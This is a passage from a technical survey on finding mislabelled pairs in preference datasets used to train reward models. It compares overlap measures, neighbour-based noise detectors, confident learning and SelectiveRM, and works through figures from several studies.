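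Always subtracting the rejected response from the chosen one gives every vector the same label, which leaves no second class to overlap with. Randomizing the order of the responses before subtracting solves this, as does entering each pair twice, as v with label +1 and as −v with label −1, provided both copies stay together when the data is split into training and test sets. With either method, a flipped label leaves the point in place but puts it in the wrong class.

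Single responses invite a different mistake. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, on five datasets in their optimal-transport study, with each response as a separate example:

| Dataset | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |

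The 39 percent in the last column is not an estimate of how many comparisons are wrong, although they read the column as an estimate of noise. The first three datasets contain ratings of individual responses, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4, while HH-RLHF and SHP contain comparisons, with SHP ranking Reddit answers by votes. In a comparison, a response chosen over something terrible can be worse than one rejected in favour of something excellent. Chehbouni and colleagues found many harmful "chosen" responses of this kind in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. A tool that is given one response at a time will flag many of these correct labels.

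Galatolo and Beloucif found a milder form of the same effect. Their probes were 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate at classifying a single response as chosen or rejected than at picking the better response in a pair.

Subtracting one response's representation from the other's removes most of what the two responses share, including the topic. A pair about wine stains can therefore be close to one about mortgages if the chosen response is the more cautious one in both pairs. An analyst who wants neighbours on the same topic should keep a representation of the prompt alongside the difference.

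### Four measures of overlap

Centroid distance, the measure Im and Li used, is the distance between the means of the two classes, ‖m₊ − m₋‖. It ignores the spread within each class and depends on the scale of the activations, which varies between layers and models.

Cohen's d corrects for spread. Along a single direction, with means m₊ and m₋ and a common standard deviation s,

d = (m₊ − m₋) / s

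By convention, a d of 0.8 counts as a large effect. Two bell curves that far apart still overlap heavily, and the best cut-off between them classifies only 66 percent of points correctly. At d = 2, the distance between the clusters in the earlier worked example, the best cut-off classifies 84 percent correctly.

A kernel two-sample test checks whether two clouds of points differ in any way, including shape. It needs a similarity function k, usually one that falls off smoothly with distance, and computes the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

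MMD² = average k within class 1 + average k within class 2 − 2 · average k between the classes

The analyst then shuffles the labels many times and counts how often a shuffle gives a value as large as the real one. A small p-value shows that the classes differ, but they may still be close together, because with enough data the test will detect even a trivial difference.

Probe accuracy is the share of unseen pairs for which a linear probe ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. It is the easiest measure to interpret because chance is 50 percent for any model or scale. But it depends on the probe, and if the responses differ only in ways that no linear classifier can detect, they will appear to overlap.

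### Overlapping clusters with distinct centres

Galatolo and Beloucif applied all four measures. They wanted to adapt language models to groups for whom few labels exist, by training a probe on at most 500 labelled pairs and using it to label 50,000 more. They first checked whether preferences were visible in the activations by comparing chosen and rejected responses from HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Nectar in pretrained and aligned models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families.

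The two clusters mostly overlapped, but their centroids were distinct, even in pretrained models. Alignment training increased the distance between centroids by up to 40 percent. When the researchers randomly shuffled the chosen and rejected labels and redrew the plots, the centroids coincided, which confirmed that the gap came from the labels. On the first principal component (the direction in which the activations vary most), the classes differed significantly in eight of nine combinations of model family and dataset. On the kernel test, they also differed significantly in eight of nine, all but Llama 3.2 on UltraFeedback (p = 0.11).

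The dataset mattered far more than the model:

| Dataset | MMD² | Probe accuracy, pretrained | Probe accuracy, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.004–0.009 | 58–62% | 58–61% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.001–0.005 | 60–63% | 60–63% |
| Nectar | 0.033–0.079 | 75–79% | 76–80% |

Pretraining data may include public datasets, so a frozen model could already have been trained on the labels. To rule this out, Galatolo and Beloucif paired Llama 2, released in July 2023, with Nectar, a dataset released that November. The probe still reached 78.3 percent.

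Their Cohen's d, computed over all dimensions at once, is harder to interpret. It ranges from 2.63 to 3.75, which they describe as three to four times the threshold for a large effect. If d had been measured along a single direction, as it usually is, these values would mean that a simple cut-off could classify between 91 and 97 percent of single responses correctly. The probes were much less accurate than that, even on pairs, which are easier to classify.

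The large number of dimensions may explain the discrepancy. Galatolo and Beloucif give no formula, but a natural extension of d divides the distance between centroids by the typical standard deviation of one coordinate. With D dimensions and n examples per class, random labels would give a d of about √(2D/n). For 1,024 dimensions and 250 examples that is 2.9, which is within the range they report. So d in many dimensions means little unless the analyst also computes it on shuffled labels. The kernel test and the probes are better evidence here because they already include a comparison with chance.

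A probe can match annotators' labels more often than annotators agree with each other. If human agreement of about 63 percent reflects independent errors on 25 percent of pairs, a perfect probe would match each annotator's labels 75 percent of the time. Galatolo and Beloucif attribute the weak separation in HH-RLHF to noisier annotation and suggest that their probe is near a ceiling set by human agreement, but the probes are well below 75 percent. Noisy labels probably explain part of the shortfall, and preferences that a linear probe can't read probably explain some of the rest.

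Some of the overlap that the linear probe found in Nectar was due to the probe and the small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. With the same model and the same 500 labels, the probe reached 75.3 percent accuracy and a fine-tuned classifier reached 85.5 percent. Qwen 3 14B reached 89.9 percent when asked directly which response was better. On HH-RLHF, by contrast, fine-tuning did no better than the probe, and all five models that the researchers asked directly scored between 47 and 51 percent.

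On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the probes' errors were concentrated on pairs of similar length, which Galatolo and Beloucif take to be the most subjective cases. The probes may instead rely on length and fail when it doesn't distinguish the responses. If the probes' most confident disagreements with the labels were mostly due to flipped labels, those pairs should look like annotation errors. A manual check of them found no consistent pattern. Nobody relabelled the pairs, so the check doesn't rule out flipped labels, but it gives little reason to expect a probe's confidence to identify them.

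Even weak separation was useful for training. In four of five models, running DPO on 50,000 HH-RLHF pairs labelled by the probe gave better results than running it on the 500 original labels alone. The advantage disappeared once the comparison model was trained on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels.

### When the overlap comes from the model

Some overlap arises because a coarse representation merges different responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) varies the number of dimensions in an embedding and gives the same score to all responses that the embedding doesn't distinguish. As dimensions are added, the embedding contributes less to the excess loss. In synthetic data, a finer embedding also exposes a larger region of cyclic preferences, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a conflict that no single score can resolve.

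Alignment training can also create overlap, which may be the most important finding in Galatolo and Beloucif's study. They examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, with each person's background. They grouped the conversations by the users' location and age and, with a pretrained model, found clusters and probe accuracy similar to those in the standard datasets. In the aligned version, the distance between the chosen and rejected centroids was much smaller or had vanished, although alignment had increased that distance for the standard datasets.

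The people, their choices and the responses were the same in both versions, so the extra overlap must have come from the model. Galatolo and Beloucif attribute it to a model losing the ability to distinguish responses by one set of preferences after being aligned to another. A developer who measured overlap only in the aligned model might conclude that these annotators were inconsistent and discard clear, stable preferences because the model had stopped representing them. This would mainly remove the preferences of groups whose tastes differ from those behind the original alignment data.

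The evidence is thinner than for the standard datasets. It consists mainly of plots and centroid distances, and the only published example is one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The paper gives no table of probe accuracies on PRISM before and after alignment. Shrinking centroid distances also don't prove that the information is lost, since a probe might still recover it from other directions. Still, a developer can with little effort measure the same pairs in a pretrained model and its aligned version, and treat overlap that appears only after alignment as a property of the model until annotators have looked at the pairs again.

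### Similar responses are not overlapping classes

The word "similar" can also describe two responses to one prompt that have nearly the same representation. This causes confusion because overlap is a property of many pairs and their labels, not of a single pair.

The best-developed measure of similarity within a pair is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Unintentional Unalignment* to predict a side effect of DPO. DPO is meant to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one, but it can do this while making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. They call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability can shift to responses with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

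Let h⁺ₖ be the hidden state from which the model predicts the k-th token of the chosen response, and h⁻ₖ the equivalent for the rejected one. Summing over each response gives S⁺ = Σ h⁺ₖ and S⁻ = Σ h⁻ₖ, and the score is

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

A higher score means more similar responses. Because hidden states tend to point in broadly similar directions, the score also rises when the rejected response is the longer one. The length-normalised version replaces the sums with averages, m⁺ and m⁻, and simplifies to

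m⁺ · (m⁻ − m⁺)

To test the score, Razin and colleagues took subsets of 512 pairs at different CHES percentiles and trained a model on each with DPO. The higher the percentile, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell. Neither the edit distance between the texts nor the inner product of their final hidden states predicted this drop.

Razin and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were already refusals. DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Training only on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop. They leave open whether such filtering helps with general instruction following.

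None of this tests whether a label is right. If m⁺ and m⁻ have the same length, the normalised score equals −½‖m⁺ − m⁻‖², which stays the same when the chosen and rejected responses are swapped, so a flipped label gets the same score as a correct one.

The earlier examples show that similarity between two responses is different from overlap between the classes. "Ash" and "Smoky" as names for a grey cat are similar and also in the overlap, because they should have similar representations, which makes their pair-difference vector short and puts it near the origin, where the two classes meet. The two replies about the wedding guest list are very different, but they belong in the overlap because people divide evenly between them. *CleanRM* uses much the same contrast, practical help against empathy, to illustrate noise, although both of its responses are appropriate. Two recipes that differ only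 in whether the chicken should reach 74 or 47 degrees are almost identical as text, but no careful annotator would hesitate between them. Filtering by CHES would remove the cat names, keep the wedding replies and quite possibly wrongly remove the recipes.

### Wording and stance

The recipe example assumes that a model places texts close together when their wording matches, even if their meanings differ in a way that matters. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, show how often this happens in text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors for search and comparison. They were working on online deliberation, where organisers want to group participants by what they write.

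One participant wrote that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Blair and colleagues made a version that reversed this stance while keeping nearly every word, and a second version that reworded the statement without changing its stance. The embedding model Sentence-T5-XL scored the reversed version as more similar to the original (0.87) than the reworded one (0.82).

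Their explanation is that developers train and test such models on tasks like search, which reward placing texts on the same topic close together. Part of the resulting vector reflects stance and values, and part reflects wording and style. When a model compares two candidate texts with an original, its preference for one over the other splits into two terms:

similarity margin = margin from stance + margin from wording

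Ordinary cosine similarity weights both terms equally. This causes little trouble on natural data, because people who agree often use similar words. Across 11 deliberation datasets, four embedding models correctly predicted 58 to 65 percent of the time which of two statements a participant would rate higher. Blair and colleagues then built 875 tests like the one above, in which similar wording points to the wrong answer. Sentence-T5-XL scored 48.3 percent, and the other three models scored between 6 and 27 percent, far worse than guessing.

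Their first remedy is to fine-tune the embedding model on synthetic examples of this kind. The second leaves the model frozen and learns a linear map L from participants' votes on the topic. It then predicts that a participant whose own text has embedding a will value a statement with embedding x at

U = −‖Lᵀa − Lᵀx‖²

The map keeps 20 dimensions, chosen to predict votes.

| Method, with Sentence-T5-XL | Natural data | Wording against stance |
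|---|---|---|
| Unchanged embeddings | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on synthetic examples | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Frozen, with a map learned for each topic | 77.6% | 81.1% |

Fine-tuning helped two of the other models much less. Their scores on the hard tests rose from 6 and 8 percent to 33 and 27 percent, still worse than chance. The learned map needed only about 50 labelled comparisons per topic to overtake the fine-tuned model. Since the map only reads out a frozen embedding, the embedding must already have contained the information about stance, obscured by differences in wording.

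Raw distance over all dimensions is a poor basis for claiming that two preference pairs conflict, even though opinions on abortion or the minimum wage differ from chatbot responses and a large language model's hidden states may handle negation better than these encoders do. It is safer to measure overlap along directions that predict choices, such as those found by a probe or a learned map, and to fit those directions on folds that exclude the pairs under test. A developer can also apply the same diagnostic by reversing the advice in some responses, keeping the wording otherwise the same, and checking whether the representation changes.

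### Recommended defaults

| Choice | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A frozen pretrained model, with any probe trained on other folds | Fine-tuning on the suspect labels can hide errors |
| Second model | An aligned version of the same model | Overlap found only after alignment probably comes from the model |
| Layer | Half to two thirds of the way up; the top layer in a reward model | Probes peak there in pretrained models; a reward model's score comes from the top |
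| Tokens | The last token, or the average over the response only | Including the prompt swamps the difference between responses |
| Object | Pair-difference vectors in random order | The label is a comparison |
| Main measure | Probe accuracy on unseen pairs | It has a fixed chance level and doesn't depend on scale |
| Control | The same measure on shuffled labels | Distances in many dimensions can look large by chance |
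| Similarity within a pair | Length-normalised CHES, reported separately | It predicts a DPO side effect and doesn't test the label |

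## Flagging labels that disagree with their neighbours

If similar pairs usually have similar labels, a label that contradicts most of its neighbours is suspect. *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (Bahri, Jiang and Gupta, 2020) traces this idea to Wilson, who in 1972 discarded training examples whose labels didn't match those of their three nearest neighbours. Researchers developed most modern versions on images with one class label each, so these methods need some adaptation to handle a choice between two responses.

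### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Bahri and colleagues measure distance inside a neural network instead of between raw inputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a preliminary model on the noisy data. If a small trusted set exists, use part of it to check whether adding the noisy data helps.
2. Record each example's vector at the logit layer, which holds the model's scores just before it converts them to probabilities.
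3. Find the example's k nearest neighbours and the most common label among them.
4. Remove the example if its own label differs, or send it to a person for review, then train the final model on what remains.

They also prove a guarantee for two-class data. Let η(x) be the probability that an example at position x has label 1, and suppose η changes smoothly with x. Wherever η is at least Δ away from one half, with a large enough sample and a suitable k, the neighbours' majority will, with high probability, contradict a label exactly when that label is the less probable one at that position. The k required grows as 1/Δ², so more neighbours are needed near an even split, and the guarantee doesn't apply at the split itself.

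The guarantee concerns improbable labels, which are not always wrong. If 80 percent of careful annotators prefer A at some position and 20 percent prefer B, the method flags every B label there, including those that record an annotator's real preference. It also misses mistakes that neighbours share. On two image datasets, deep k-NN did worse than competing methods when the injected errors consistently swapped particular classes, a pattern meant to mimic confusion between similar categories.

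### Searching both orientations of a pair

A label of +1 means the annotator chose the first response. Swapping the responses in a pair flips the sign of both the pair-difference vector d and the label, so (d, +1) and (−d, −1) record the same choice. If the file stores responses in random order, a search that compares vectors only as stored will miss about half of the relevant neighbours.

Suppose the red-wine pair lists the cold-water response first and has a difference vector of (2, 1) and the mistaken label −1. A correctly labelled pair about grass stains lists the bad advice first and has a vector of (−2.1, −0.9) and the same label. As stored, the vectors are 4.5 apart and the labels match. Swapping the grass-stain responses changes that pair's vector to (2.1, 0.9) and its label to +1. The vectors are now 0.14 apart and the labels conflict, as they should.

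A simple way to cover both orientations is to store each pair i as v_i, the chosen response's representation minus the rejected one's. The neighbours of pair i are the pairs whose vectors have the largest absolute cosine similarity to v_i. A neighbour's label agrees with pair i's label if the similarity is positive and conflicts with it if the similarity is negative.

The neighbour search should exclude the pair itself in either orientation, because it always agrees with its own label. It should also exclude other turns of the same conversation, which are too similar to count as independent evidence. Near-ties are harder to check because their difference vectors are short. With Euclidean distance, both orientations of a neighbour are then almost equally close to the near-tie, and they imply opposite labels. Cosine similarity ignores length, but the direction of a very short vector may be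 mostly noise.

### Nine neighbours against a label, or five

Suppose the mislabelled red-wine pair has ten nearest neighbours, and nine of them have labels that favour treating the stain gently, which conflicts with the pair's own label. Suppose also that the wedding-guest pair has ten nearest neighbours, five with labels that favour sympathy and five with labels that favour practical advice.

Let q be the share of neighbours whose labels agree with the recorded one, 0.1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. If labels flip at a constant rate e, the earlier formula gives the share of annotators who truly prefer the recorded choice, p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e), and the chance that the label is a flip, e(1 − p)/q:

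| Assumed flip rate | Chance of a flip, nine of ten disagree | Chance of a flip, five of ten disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The nine-to-one label is about nine or ten times as likely to be a flip at every flip rate. But flips account for all the dissent only when the rate is 10 percent. At 2 percent, the dissenting label is more likely to be a genuine minority choice than a flip.

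Ten neighbours are also a small sample. Where annotators split evenly, more than half of the ten will disagree with a given label 38 percent of the time by chance, and nine or more will disagree 1 percent of the time. These figures hold only if the neighbours' labels are independent. In HH-RLHF, about twenty workers supplied most of the data, so several neighbours' labels may reflect one person's habits.

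### Estimating the flip rate from agreement

The table shows why a detector needs an estimate of e. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) gives a way to estimate e without trusted labels. The method assumes k-nearest-neighbour label clusterability, meaning every example has the same true class as its k nearest neighbours. It needs this only for the two nearest neighbours, and one class may form several separate clusters.

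Under this assumption, an example and its two neighbours provide three noisy readings of one true class. Let p₁ be the share of examples whose true class is 1, e₁ the chance that a true 1 is recorded as 2, and e₂ the chance of the reverse. If the errors are independent, then

P(first label is 1) = p₁(1 − e₁) + (1 − p₁)e₂

P(first two labels are 1) = p₁(1 − e₁)² + (1 − p₁)e₂²

P(all three labels are 1) = p₁(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p₁)e₂³

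The estimator finds each example's two nearest neighbours, counts how often each pattern of labels occurs, and searches for the error rates that best reproduce those counts. Zhu and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if each true class is more likely to be labelled correctly than as any other class and the matrix of error rates is invertible. They can run the estimator separately on local groups of examples to allow for error rates that vary.

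Preference pairs in random order need less machinery. Neither position is special, so p₁ is one half and the two flip rates are equal. Nearest neighbours then agree when both labels are right or both are flipped:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e², so e = (1 − √(2 · agreement − 1)) / 2

If neighbouring labels agree 82 percent of the time, the estimated flip rate is 10 percent. But they would also agree 82 percent of the time if nobody made a mistake and 90 percent of annotators preferred the same response. The second explanation is excluded because, under the clusterability assumption, every neighbourhood has a single true answer.

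Even modest real disagreement among annotators inflates the estimated flip rate. Suppose annotators agree on 80 percent of pairs and split evenly on the other 20 percent, with 5 percent of labels flipped throughout. Neighbouring labels match 90.5 percent of the time in the first group and 50 percent in the second, or 82.4 percent overall. The estimated flip rate is 9.8 percent, nearly twice the true rate.

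Poor representations have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues found that with a network trained on clean labels, 99.99 percent of images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class photograph dataset, shared their true class with both nearest neighbours. When they trained the network until it fitted labels with 40 percent noise, the figure was about 79 percent for CIFAR-10 and between 65 and 68 percent for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

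### Voting and ranking

Zhu, Dong and Liu (2022), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, turned these ideas into two detectors that use frozen features. The voting detector flags a label if it differs from the majority label among the ten nearest neighbours, with ties broken at random. The ranking detector scores each label by the cosine similarity between the recorded class and the neighbours' label shares. Within each recorded class, it flags the lowest-scoring examples, using the estimated noise rates to decide how many. If the estimator implies that 10 percent of the labels in a class are wrong, the detector flags the lowest-scoring 10 percent.

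With only two classes, sorting by this score is the same as sorting by how many neighbours disagree, so the detectors differ mainly in where they stop. Applied to the mixed dataset above, with ten independent neighbours per pair, they give:

| Rule | Share of data flagged | Flips found | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 14.0% | 90% | 32% |
| Ranking, with the inflated 9.8% estimate | 9.8% | 86% | 44% |
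| At least nine of ten neighbours disagree | 3.9% | 73% | 95% |

Majority voting flags half of all labels in the evenly split regions, although only 5 percent of them are flips. Ranking flags the clear cases first, but its estimate is too high, so it then flags contested pairs to fill its quota. A strict threshold avoids most contested pairs but misses more flips. In real data the boundary between clear and contested regions is gradual, so 95 percent is optimistic.

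More neighbours don't always help. Zhu and colleagues give a lower bound on the chance of a correct vote. It is the product of the chance that all k neighbours share the example's true class and the chance that flipped labels don't overturn the majority. As k grows, the second term rises but the first falls. At 40 percent noise, going from 5 neighbours to 20 raises the second term by about half. If all the neighbours share the example's true class in 80 percent of five-neighbour groups, using 20 raises the bound only if the same is true of at least 53 percent of twenty-neighbour groups.

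They tested both detectors on CIFAR images labelled by crowdworkers, who got about 16 percent of the labels wrong in CIFAR-10 and 40 percent in CIFAR-100. Scores are F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of errors found. In the "own features" columns, confident learning and deep k-NN use a network trained on the noisy labels, while voting and ranking use one trained on the images without labels. In the other columns, all four methods use the same frozen features from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

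| Detector | CIFAR-10, own features | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CIFAR-100, own features | CIFAR-100, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 55.9 | 69.8 | 64.6 | 67.6 |
| Deep k-NN | 56.2 | 83.0 | 57.4 | 72.3 |
| Voting | 82.3 | 87.4 | 73.2 | 76.3 |
| Ranking | 83.3 | 87.5 | 74.7 | 79.2 |

Most of the ranking detector's advantage over deep k-NN came from the features, since deep k-NN's CIFAR-10 score rose by 27 points when it switched to CLIP features. The comparison uses a reimplementation of deep k-NN because Bahri and colleagues hadn't released code. The ranking detector's own CIFAR-10 score ranged from 60.0, with a network trained on CIFAR-100 images without labels, to 98.4, with one trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels. These results support searching for neighbours in a frozen model's features, but they are weak evidence that the method will work on preference data. Galatolo and Beloucif's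 probes predicted the chosen response in HH-RLHF only about 60 percent of the time, so neighbouring labels there probably agree much less often than in CIFAR.

### Keeping only the core of each class

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise*, use the structure of a whole class as well as each example's nearest neighbours to filter labels. They link every example to its nearest neighbours, then delete the links between examples with different labels. This should leave correctly labelled examples joined in one large group and isolate the mislabelled ones. The filter keeps the largest connected group in each class and discards the rest.

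Examples with flipped labels can still fall at the edge of a large group, so a second step keeps an example only if a minimum share of its neighbours have the same label. Wu and colleagues suggest starting with a minimum of about three quarters and lowering it towards one half. The network trains on the examples kept, and the filter runs again every five epochs using the network's new representations. With 40 percent of CIFAR-100 labels flipped at random, test accuracy was 50.4 percent with ordinary training, 57.3 percent with only the largest groups kept, and 62.0 percent with the full filter.

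The method is designed to discard uncertain examples near the boundary, so it would remove near-ties and contested pairs as well as pairs with flipped labels. It also assumes that the region where each class is clearly correct is connected, which is doubtful for preference pairs because people prefer responses for unrelated reasons. Pairs decided by safety may form one group and pairs decided by brevity another, and the filter would discard the smaller group even if its labels were consistent.

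### How well the flags held up on safety data

The ranking detector has had one large test on the kind of text developers use to make chatbots harmless. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, applied it to eleven datasets. Seven come from Jigsaw Civil Comments, about two million online comments with labels for toxicity, insults, threats and so on. The others are BeaverTails and SafeRLHF from the PKU group, and Anthropic's harmlessness and red-team conversations. Ten of the eleven have a separate label for each text or conversation. The Anthropic harmlessness data consists of comparisons, and the researchers split each pair into two conversations, one labelled harmless and the other harmful.

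One study turned each text into a vector with an off-the-shelf sentence encoder, estimated noise rates from neighbouring labels, and flagged and corrected the lowest-ranked labels. The share flagged ranged from 2.2 percent for obscenity to 15.1 percent for the Anthropic harmlessness data, with an average of 6.16 percent. The abstract reports finding and fixing 6.16 percent label errors, but that figure is the share of labels the algorithm flagged.

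In-house annotators checked labels only for Civil Comments. They reviewed 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 unflagged ones, and judged 415 of the flagged labels and 189 of the unflagged labels wrong. Flagged labels were therefore about twice as likely to be wrong, but most of them were right. Reversing all 1,000 would have corrected 415 labels and made 585 correct ones wrong.

Zhu and colleagues report a hit rate of 68.7 percent, because 415 of the 604 errors that annotators found were in the flagged half of the labels they checked. But the algorithm flagged only 4.8 percent of toxicity labels, so flagged labels were heavily over-represented in that check. Weighting the flagged and unflagged samples by their true shares gives an overall error rate of about 20 percent, and the detector found about a tenth of those errors.

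Some of these errors are probably disagreements. A comment counts as toxic in the study if at least 30 percent of its original annotators called it toxic, so a reviewer could reasonably agree with the others, who may be as many as 70 percent. The reviewers confirmed 73 of the 97 flags that would have changed a label to non-toxic, but only 342 of the 903 that would have changed one to toxic.

The study also estimates that flagging saves about 90 percent of the human effort needed to find missed toxic comments, assuming that 3 percent of all comments are toxic but labelled non-toxic. Judging by the review samples, finding errors of either kind takes about half as much effort when reviewers check flagged comments instead of random ones.

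Training on the corrected labels raised the F1 scores of two language models on a test set made from the 2,000 reviewed comments, from 47.3 to 53.9 for BERT and from 41.3 to 55.2 for GPT-2. The algorithm had flagged half of these test comments, so the gains are larger than they would be on ordinary comments.

### Confident learning and the 39 percent

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced in *Confident Learning* (2019), compares an example's label with a classifier's prediction instead of with the labels of neighbouring examples. The method, which Cleanlab implements, needs cross-fitted predictions, meaning that each prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that example. The original work used four folds, and *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) explains that predictions would be overconfident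 without cross-fitting.

Next, the method sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives the class among examples labelled with it. If an example labelled "rejected" has a probability of "chosen" above the threshold for "chosen", the method counts it as a mislabelled chosen example. A table of these counts, arranged by recorded label and the class the method assigns, gives an estimate of how often each class is mistaken for the other. The thresholds compensate for the classifier's systematic over- or underconfidence about one class. The method assumes that the error rate depends on the true class and not on the individual example.

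Cleanlab flagged 39 percent of HH-RLHF but only 4 percent of HelpSteer in the runs described earlier. Pan and colleagues don't say how they formed the labels for these runs. But each response was very likely a separate example, because their reward models score one prompt and response at a time, and the 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are about twice the number of comparisons in that dataset.

In that case the method can report many errors where there are none. Suppose response quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two responses in a pair are independent, and the annotator always picks the better one. A response of quality q is then chosen with probability q. Suppose the classifier predicts exactly this probability. The average of q among chosen responses is 2/3, so that is the threshold for "chosen". One in six responses above it is labelled "rejected" because it was paired with a better one.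 By symmetry, one in six responses below 1/3 is labelled "chosen" because it was paired with a worse one. Confident learning would estimate that 17 percent of the labels are wrong, although every comparison is correct.

Real pairs are harder because two responses to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, so knowing that one is good doesn't help much in predicting whether it won. If the classifier can't predict the label at all, its probabilities scatter around one half, the thresholds are also about one half, and the method flags about half the data.

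The Anthropic harmlessness data came close to this limit in the safety study. After splitting the pairs, Zhu and colleagues estimated that a text was about equally likely to have either label regardless of its true class, which they attributed mainly to the split. BERT and GPT-2, trained on the raw labels, correctly predicted held-out labels 49.7 and 50.3 percent of the time, respectively.

The gap between 4 percent for HelpSteer's ratings and 39 percent for HH-RLHF's comparisons therefore reflects the type of label at least as much as any difference in accuracy. A low figure also does not prove that labels are clean. On Civil Comments, the neighbour-based detector flagged under 5 percent of toxicity labels, but reviewers rejected 19 percent of those it did not flag.

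Classifying pairs would remove the problem of relative labels, but the method would still count unpredictable labels as errors. If each pair's recorded choice can be predicted from its representation with only 60 percent accuracy, neighbouring labels agree 52 percent of the time, and the formula above gives a flip rate of 40 percent. The figure would be the same whether the annotators were careless, they disagreed with each other, or the representation didn't capture what they cared about.

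### SelectiveRM

The most recent of these methods moves the neighbour comparison into training. SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues presented in 2026, uses optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one collection to another as cheaply as possible. One collection contains the recorded examples, each a text with a label. The other contains the same texts with the reward model's current predictions. Matching recorded example i to prediction j costs

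C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

where z is a frozen embedding, r_i the recorded label, r̂_j the prediction, and ℓ the loss for predicting r̂_j when the label is r_i. A match is cheap only if the texts are similar and the prediction fits the label.

Suppose a bad response is labelled "good". The mismatch score for pairing it with another text is their squared distance plus the log loss of the label under the model's prediction for that text. A similar text at a squared distance of 0.1, with a predicted 0.1 chance of being good, scores 0.1 + 2.3 = 2.4. A text that the model rates 0.9 fits the label better, but at a squared distance of 4 it scores 4.1. A correctly labelled example with a similar neighbour scores about 0.2. Ordinary optimal transport must match every example, so it includes the 2.4 match. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of the total, leaving out the examples with the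 highest scores, and the model trains on the remaining matches. Where the model predicts 0.5, either label scores 0.69 plus the squared distance, so labels in the overlap are dropped only after the clear contradictions.

The fraction κ matters a great deal. Performance peaked when it was close to the true share of clean labels, and Pan and colleagues set it to one minus Cleanlab's noise estimate. On HH-RLHF, that rule would discard 39 percent of the examples, but they didn't run SelectiveRM on HH-RLHF or SHP. They used three datasets with low Cleanlab estimates, converted the ratings to high or low, treated those labels as the truth and flipped 20 percent of the training labels. A small network on top of a frozen reward model's embeddings then predicted the labels of an unaltered test set. Mean squared error, where lower is better, was:

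| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best of the rival methods | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM without embedding distance | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM had the lowest error on all three, though only narrowly on UltraFeedback. Without the embedding distance, it did about as well as the best competing method, so most of the gain over ordinary training came from leaving out examples whose labels the model couldn't fit, and the representations added a smaller improvement. Qwen2.5-7B was also somewhat safer when trained against the SelectiveRM reward model. It scored 0.745 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 0.727 when the reward model was trained the ordinary way.

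Pan and colleagues motivate the method with errors that depend on the example, but the flip rates they say they varied depend only on the true label. Such flips leave mislabelled examples surrounded by examples with the opposite label, where any neighbour-based method has the best chance of finding them. The experiments also use ratings of single responses, so they don't test whether the method can find wrong choices between two responses.

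The theory assumes that texts close together in the embedding have similar true rewards. The recipes that differ only in cooking temperature (74 or 47 degrees) violate this assumption, as do Blair and colleagues' statements with nearly the same wording but opposite stances. The proof also requires a bounded loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, but the cross-entropy loss used in the experiments is unbounded and does not satisfy it. The error bound covers only the examples that SelectiveRM keeps. If the method excludes a coherent minority because their labels contradict those of their neighbours, the bound does not limit the reward model's error on that group's preferences.

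## Flagging labels by reward gap, influence and learned features

Since embedding distances added little to SelectiveRM, developers might skip the neighbour search and use the reward gap, which they can compute for every pair with any reward model. They can also estimate how each label affects the model's predictions on trusted pairs, or replace raw hidden states with learned features that people can interpret. These methods are alternatives to geometric detection, although some of them are also geometric.

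### Ten reward models vote on each pair

Wang and colleagues, whose study supplied the running-routine example of a near-tie, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the order of the data for each. They then computed the mean and standard deviation of the ten reward gaps for every training pair. The mean was below zero for about 25 percent of the pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. Three of their examples show the range:

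| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
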